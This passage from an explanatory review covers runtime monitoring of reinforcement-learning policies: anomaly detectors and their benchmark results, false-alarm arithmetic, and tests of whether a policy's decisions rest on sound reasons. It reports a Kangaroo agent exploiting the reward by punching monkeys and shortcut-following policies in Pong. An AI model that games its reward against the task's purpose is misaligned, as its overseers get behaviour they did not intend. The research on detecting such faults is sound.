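$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\, \bigl\|s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\bigr\|^2$$

Here ŝ^(m,k) is sample k from network m. The score is low if any sample is close to the actual next state, so ordinary randomness doesn't automatically trigger an alarm.

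Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) present ACTI in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. Some steps are always hard to predict, such as the moment a robot's foot hits the ground, so ACTI compares each score with the normal average and spread at the same step of an episode. It then averages the results over the last 20 steps. ACTI also trains a second model to predict the previous state from the next one, but Mittag and colleagues recommend a version without this model, which was just as accurate and slightly faster to respond.

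A monitor based on a dynamics model can fail to detect that a policy has entered an unfamiliar region if the physics there is the same, because the model's predictions may remain accurate.

### Deviation in attributions

A detector based on attributions would record Shapley values or similar scores for many ordinary decisions, group those decisions by state, and flag any new decision whose scores differ too much from those in its group. There is little direct evidence that this works.

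*Post-hoc Explainability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis by Poché (2021), contains the closest test. It examines one agent in a capture-the-flag game. The agent has 19 inputs and four outputs, which gives 76 attributions per step. Poché compared a heat map of the attributions in one episode with the average over 100 episodes. They differed clearly for an output that controls firing. In episodes that start on the left, this output usually stays at its maximum throughout, but in this episode it stayed at its minimum for the first 30 steps.

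The attributions pointed to unusual behaviour, but the actions alone would have revealed it too. Poché had also selected the episode because its behaviour was easy to see, so this was not a blind test. In a separate experiment, he clustered steps by their observations, actions and attributions. Many of the smallest clusters contained a single outlier. He merged these clusters into larger ones to make the results easier to read, and did not investigate whether the outliers were faults.

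Bezold and colleagues recommend using SHAP to check individual edge cases in their compressed-air controller, which also differs from an automatic alarm. Neither study measures how many faults attributions would catch or how many false alarms they would cause. False alarms could be common because attributions can change sharply when a policy switches actions, and because the way credit is split between correlated inputs is partly arbitrary.

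### How well detectors work in benchmarks

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests eight detectors on a DQN policy for LunarLander. Each episode lasts up to 500 steps, and an anomaly begins about a third of the way through. Many detectors' scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so the benchmark compares each score with that of a normal episode at the same step. This comparison showed that one detector that had seemed very accurate was barely better than chance.

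The table shows the detector that best separated normal from anomalous steps for eight of the nine anomalies. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps that score above a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps. The delay uses a separate threshold, set on normal data.

| Anomaly | Best detector | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Time-series statistics | 0% | 0.1 |
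| Missing readings | Time-series statistics | 0% | 0.9 |
| Sudden shift in readings | State density | 0.6% | 0 |
| Stuck engine control | State density | 50.9% | 45 |
| Exaggerated movement | PEDM | 17.0% | 297 |
| Gradually exaggerated movement | PEDM | 48.7% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 84.6% | 323 |
| Exaggerated movement with main engine only | PEDM | 87.6% | 334 |

A delay of 334 means the alarm never went off. PEDM's long delays are largely due to its threshold, which was the highest score on a set of normal data. This keeps false alarms rare, but PEDM does not detect most anomalies until very late.

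The easiest anomalies to detect are also the least informative about safety. The researchers added the noise, missing values and shifts to recordings of completed flights, so the policy never reacted to them. Detecting them therefore doesn't show whether they would have caused a crash.

The ACTI study tests 15 detectors on six tasks, including LunarLander, three simulated robots and a version of Breakout, with ten policies per task. Its main comparison uses noisy readings, missing readings, sudden shifts and stuck controls. AUROC is the probability that an anomalous step scores higher than a normal one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

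| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| DEXTER (time-series statistics) | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Unusual state-action pairs | 0.862 | 35.0% | 59.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance between states | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |

ACTI's lead was largest for the mildest anomalies, with an AUROC of 0.923 against 0.827 for PEDM. The Mahalanobis detector used the states rather than the policy's internal features, so its result is weak evidence about Zhang and colleagues' method. The study is also a poor test of detectors for unusual actions, because when a control was stuck, the detectors received the action the policy had requested rather than the one the robot took.

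PEDM responded much faster here than in the LunarLander study, probably in large part because its threshold was lower. About 5% of normal steps exceeded this lower threshold.

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three ways of measuring a network's uncertainty and found that ensembles, which combine several networks, worked best. But in the later ACTI study, a detector based on disagreement within an ensemble came ninth.

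### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step sounds low, but a monitor checks every step. If the steps were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a 200-step episode would be

$$1 - (1-0.01)^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Suppose one episode in 100 has a real fault and the monitor always detects it. About 86 of the other 99 episodes would trigger a false alarm, so only about one in 87 episodes with an alarm would have a real fault. Operators would soon ignore the monitor. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, nearly every episode would have at least one false alarm, and the average would be ten.

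To keep the risk of a false alarm below 1% per episode, the rate per step would have to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000 steps. Setting such a threshold reliably requires far more than 20,000 normal steps. The ACTI study set its thresholds with 20 episodes per policy, or at most 20,000 steps.

Consecutive states are similar, so false alarms tend to come in runs rather than independently. If they always came in blocks of ten steps, a 200-step episode would have only 20 independent chances of a false alarm, and the probability of at least one would fall to 18%. The average number of alarmed steps would still be two. An engineer should therefore measure false alarms per episode instead of calculating them from the rate per step.

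### Pooling evidence over time

A monitor can reduce false alarms by averaging its scores over several steps. Suppose normal scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises their mean to 1. A threshold on single scores that gives a 1% false-alarm rate catches only 9% of faulty steps. The average of 20 scores has a standard deviation of 0.22. A threshold of 0.8 on this average gives a false-alarm rate of 0.02% per step, so at most about 3.5% of normal 200-step episodes have a false alarm. It detects the fault at 81% of steps once all 20 scores come from faulty steps.

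Averaging delays detection. The average typically needs about 16 faulty steps to reach 0.8. In cart-pole, that takes a third of a second, but a wrong push can end the episode in two steps. Averaging is better suited to slow problems such as motor wear. In the ACTI study, extending the average from one step to 20 raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for medium anomalies but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

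Another approach, CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal level:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here e_t is the current score, ν is its normal average and k is a small allowance. With ν = 1 and k = 0.5, a fault that raises the score to 2 adds 0.5 to the running sum at each step, so the sum reaches a threshold of 5 after ten steps. A single score of 4 adds 2.5, which the next five normal steps cancel. CUSUM did poorly in the ACTI study, with an average delay of 183 steps, so even a sensible way of combining scores over time can't make up for scores that barely respond to the fault.

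Averages can also hide a change in the pattern of readings. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) found that leading detectors failed when errors in consecutive readings were related, as when a sensor slowly drifts back and forth. The paper's method, DEXTER, computes 794 statistics from the recent readings of each input and looks for unusual combinations. In the ACTI study, DEXTER typically took 18 milliseconds per step and up to 117 milliseconds on the largest task, while a cart-pole step lasts only 20 milliseconds.

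Aljaafari and colleagues replace the 794 statistics with two: the average of the recent readings and the similarity of the latest reading to the others. They report that this takes about 600 times less computation and is on average about five percentage points more accurate than strong existing detectors.

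## Judging whether a decision rests on sound reasons

A policy can take an ordinary, successful action for a bad reason, which a monitor that flags unusual decisions may miss. For example, a driving policy might stop at junctions only because the car in front stops. It would drive well in traffic but run red lights on an empty road. An explanation is credible if an expert could accept the reason it gives and if changing that reason changes the decision as expected.

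### A credibility check in three steps

1. State the reason as a claim that could be wrong, such as "the car stops because the light is red". A vaguer claim, such as "the policy pays attention to the light", is hard to test.
2. Compare the claim with what experts know about the task.
3. Intervene. Change the stated reason and leave everything else alone, then do the reverse. If the light is the reason, the car should drive on when the light turns green, and removing the car in front should make no difference.

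The second step can raise doubts about a policy without showing whether it is wrong. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) extracts formulas from a policy that divides traffic between a private link and the public Internet. Under one formula, the policy sends more traffic over the Internet as the Internet link loses more data, the opposite of what an engineer would expect. The policy may have learned a mistake, or it may treat losses as a sign of heavy demand everywhere. Raising the loss while holding demand fixed would show whether the policy responds to the loss itself.

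It is easier to show that a policy can't be trusted than to show that it can. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) extract decision trees from models that look for patterns in network traffic, then search the trees for shortcuts. They point out that one confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but finding none doesn't prove that it can be. They also build several trees and keep the one that agrees most with the others, because a single tree may give a reason that depends on the examples used to train it.

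### Following the opponent's paddle in Pong

Kohler and colleagues' Pong program sometimes followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found the same shortcut in other policies. The game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996 over 100,000 frames of random play.

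The researchers found the shortcut with an agent called a SCoBot, which makes decisions in readable stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions. The second computes relations between them, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree. In the Pong tree, the decision they examined depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The researchers suggest that the policy relied on the paddles instead because the ball flickers on the screen.

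Saliency maps had not revealed this. For ordinary policies that play from the screen, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seem a sensible basis for a decision. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible and let it keep playing, both these policies and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play, which loses nearly every point.

A screen without an opponent never occurs in training, so the unfamiliar input could have caused part of the drop. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. Performance fell again.

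To correct the policy, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent. It averaged 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 for the earlier SCoBot, and could also play against the invisible opponent. The new agent also lacked some other inputs, such as colours, but the result still shows that the task doesn't require the opponent's position.

Sometimes the reward doesn't match the purpose of the task. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. A policy that stays on the bottom floor and punches has a sound reason judged by the reward, but not by the game's purpose. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, and the new agent completed the level.

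In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested policies on changed versions of many Atari games. They chose changes that should make a game easier, or no harder, for people, such as removing the dangerous monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo. About 130 people each practised one game, then played the original and a changed version. Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that play from the screen, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them.

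Everyone played the changed version last, so practice may explain some of the human improvement. A drop in score also doesn't show why the agent failed. An agent that fails after a colour change may have based its decisions on colour, or it may be unable to recognise the objects. The Pong result is more informative because the tree pointed to a specific shortcut before the researchers tested for it.

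### A sepsis policy that may follow the previous dose

The Pong researchers could test their suspicion by changing the game. The suspected shortcut in Gross's study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder to confirm. The study's model is based on about 17,000 intensive-care patient records. Of its 717 states, 716 are groups of similar patient conditions. The other is a starting state that leads to those groups in the proportions found among admitted patients. The policy chooses among 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

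Gross calculated that the probability of survival in this model is 0.8751 under the best possible policy and 0.633 under the worst. The policy first learned to imitate an optimal one, then trained for another 25,000 episodes in which a safety filter replaced any action that was not optimal. The finished network matched the best possible survival probability.

The warning sign was the policy's heavy reliance on the previous four hours' fluid dose, its most important input in 93.4% of states. The treatments it chose showed no obvious fault. The policy gives no treatment in 32.4% of states. About 54% of patients receive the maximum dose of fluid without vasopressors at some point, and about 10% receive the maximum dose of both.

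This is why Gross suspects that the policy mainly adjusts the last dose. This could work well in the model, because past doses are related to the patient's condition in the records, but it could fail in a hospital where doctors give fluid differently. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and treatment has changed since then.

The importance scores support only the weaker conclusion that the network's output is sensitive to the previous dose. A policy could have this sensitivity without a dosing habit. Each patient state is a group of records, and the policy receives the group's average for each of the 47 inputs. Suppose the average previous dose is 183.4 millilitres in one group and 187.9 in another. The network could use this difference to tell the groups apart, then choose the action it learned for each. Shuffling these values would disrupt the policy even if it didn't base the new dose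 on the old one.

This is plausible because the network was trained only to produce a correct action for each of 716 fixed lists of numbers. The scale of the inputs could also matter. If fluid volumes in millilitres were not rescaled before entering the network, shuffling them would change its calculations far more than shuffling much smaller numbers such as blood acidity.

The policy's actions in the model can't settle the question either. The policy reaches every state and achieves the best possible survival, so its action must be optimal in every state. Any habit it has therefore does no harm in the model and would matter only for patients whose measurements differ from the group averages.

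Several tests could help distinguish a habit from recognition:

- Hold the other 46 inputs fixed and raise the previous dose gradually. A steady rise in the recommended dose would suggest a habit, while erratic jumps would suggest that the network uses the number to recognise groups. The altered patients would not match any group in the model, so this evidence would be imperfect.
- Retrain the policy several times without the previous dose. If a different input dominates each time, the network probably just needs some number that separates the groups.
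- Give the original and retrained policies the measurements of individual patients instead of group averages. If the original follows the last dose when the patient's condition has changed, and the retrained policies don't, this would be much stronger evidence of a habit.

Even if the policy were confirmed to depend on the previous dose, that wouldn't be wrong in itself, since doctors also consider how much fluid a patient has already had. But the policy might give too little weight to everything else. A clinician would have to judge this, and Gross states that medical interpretation is outside the study's expertise. Gross also repeats a warning from Choudhary and colleagues, who created the benchmark, against using it to draw conclusions that guide medical practice.

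### When the previous action is a sound reason

Pensieve, a video-streaming controller, has a similar pattern, but with a better justification. It downloads video in chunks and chooses each chunk's bitrate, and so its picture quality. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) converted Pensieve's network into a decision tree with a method based on VIPER. The first two levels of the tree test only the bitrate of the previous chunk.

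*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) explains that Pensieve's objective includes avoiding abrupt changes in bitrate. The controller can't do this without taking the previous bitrate into account, so relying on it isn't just another habit. The sepsis reward, by contrast, depends only on survival and includes no penalty for changing the dose.

Meng and colleagues used the finding to redesign the network. They connected the previous bitrate directly to the output layer and retrained the network, which improved its score for viewing quality by 5.1% on average. The improvement supports their view that this input is useful, but it doesn't prove that the original network used it well.

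Meng and colleagues found a real fault in Pensieve, which rarely chose two of its six bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kilobits per second. On a steady connection where 2,850 was always the best choice, it chose that bitrate only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. They suggest that training reinforced the four bitrates that did well early on until the policy rarely chose the other two.

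The decision tree copied this fault, so its agreement with the network did not show that either was right. The researchers found the fault by counting the policy's choices and comparing them with the best ones, not by reading the tree. The tree did make the fault easier to repair. Adding more examples of the neglected bitrates to its training data produced a tree that outperformed the network by about 1% on average.

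Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, examined network controllers that also receive forecasts, for example of the available bandwidth. They built a small graph for each measurement to separate the influence of its current value from that of its forecast. Their explanations showed that some forecasts did not match the decisions and that some rewards encouraged counterproductive behaviour. A redesigned video controller achieved a 9% higher average bitrate. However, a higher bitrate can also cause more interruptions, so bitrate alone does not fully measure viewing quality.

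### What would have changed the action

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed the policy's action. For a state x and an alternative action a′, the usual aim is to find the nearest state x′ in which the policy takes that action:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(x')=a'$$

Here d measures the size of the change. Suppose a cart-pole policy adds the pole's lean in degrees to 0.2 times its rotation speed in degrees per second, counting right as positive, and pushes right whenever the sum is positive. If the pole leans 1 degree and rotates at 5 degrees per second, the sum is 2, so the policy pushes right. It would have pushed left if the pole had leaned more than 1 degree to the left with the same rotation, or if it had rotated left at more than 5 degrees per second with the same lean. Which change counts as smaller depends on how d compares degrees with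 degrees per second.

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023) explain in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* that when the input is an image, the smallest change that alters the action is often a pattern of noise too faint to see. This is an adversarial example, the kind of input that attackers use to fool a network. It reveals a weakness in the network but doesn't give a person an understandable reason for the decision.

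Other methods train a network to generate realistic altered images, but the images can show impossible situations. When Samadi and colleagues ran two such methods, one generated a Pong screen with two paddles for the same player, and the other placed cars off the road. Many policies also receive several consecutive frames, so the altered frames must be consistent with each other. For example, a car can't jump 50 metres from one frame to the next.

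Samadi and colleagues avoid editing images directly:

1. Train or obtain a policy that acts on images.
2. Train a smaller network to imitate it from a list of objects, with each car's position and speed.
3. Use the smaller network's gradients to find small changes to the list that would change its action.
4. Test the same changes on the original policy, and keep only those that change its action too.

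Without the last step, the explanation might apply only to the surrogate. The researchers say their method guarantees plausible counterfactuals. Using a list of objects prevents invisible noise, but the search can still put two cars in the same place, so it also needs rules about which positions and speeds are possible.

An impossible counterfactual can mislead because it describes a change of action in circumstances that never arise. The policy's response in those circumstances may also be arbitrary, because training never constrained it. In the sepsis model, for instance, a counterfactual might indicate that the policy would have withheld fluid if the previous dose had been zero. If no group of patients combines a previous dose of zero with the other 46 values, this is little evidence of how the policy treats any patient in the model.

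But requiring every counterfactual to resemble the training data would hide shortcuts. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle is almost always level with the ball, so a realistic counterfactual would move both together and couldn't show which one the policy follows. A real game could include an opponent that stands still, even though training never does. It is therefore more useful to limit counterfactuals to situations that could occur where the policy will be used, whether or not they occurred in training.

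### Whether explanations help people predict failures

People can find an explanation convincing without being able to predict what the policy will do. StateMask's survey asked people which explanation matched their intuition, while the CAPS and ATA studies asked participants to predict actions. Predicting when the policy will fail is a harder test and more relevant to safety.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 270 people. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. The three types of explanation were scores for expected reward and expected risk at particular moments, a CAPS graph of the whole policy, and a graph with the scores added. Participants said what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They answered for an unprotected agent and for one with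 an added safety mechanism.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, protected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 48% | 69% |
| Graph only | 60% | 74% |
| Graph with scores | 60% | 77% |

The graphs helped more than the scores alone, especially for the unprotected agent, which was more likely to fail. Adding scores to the graphs made no difference for that agent. For the protected agent, it brought a gain of about four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, since each percentage comes from 270 answers.

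The results combine all three questions, so they don't show how well people predicted failure. Participants had also watched videos of the agent failing under attack and of the protected agent succeeding, so some may have remembered the outcome instead of working it out from the explanation. Every group received an explanation, so the study can't show whether any of the explanations was better than none.

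Shefin and colleagues also asked people which of two agents was safer and how confident they were in their choice. Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had understood the agents. With one safety mechanism, 40% of those who saw the scores alone chose correctly, which is worse than guessing. Yet 53% of the confidence ratings reported for this group were 4 or 5 out of 5. With another mechanism, 90% of those who saw the graph chose correctly, but 45% of the ratings were that high.

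The explanations themselves may be part of the difficulty, because even someone who read the combined graph perfectly would often have predicted the wrong action. The graph predicted the agent's action correctly in 63% of steps without an attack but only 43% during one. For the three protected agents, it was correct in 32% to 34% of steps.

A better test would include a group without explanations, ask everyone to predict the outcomes of new episodes before seeing them, and record confidence separately for correct and incorrect predictions. If explanations made people more confident but no more accurate, they would be raising trust without improving understanding.
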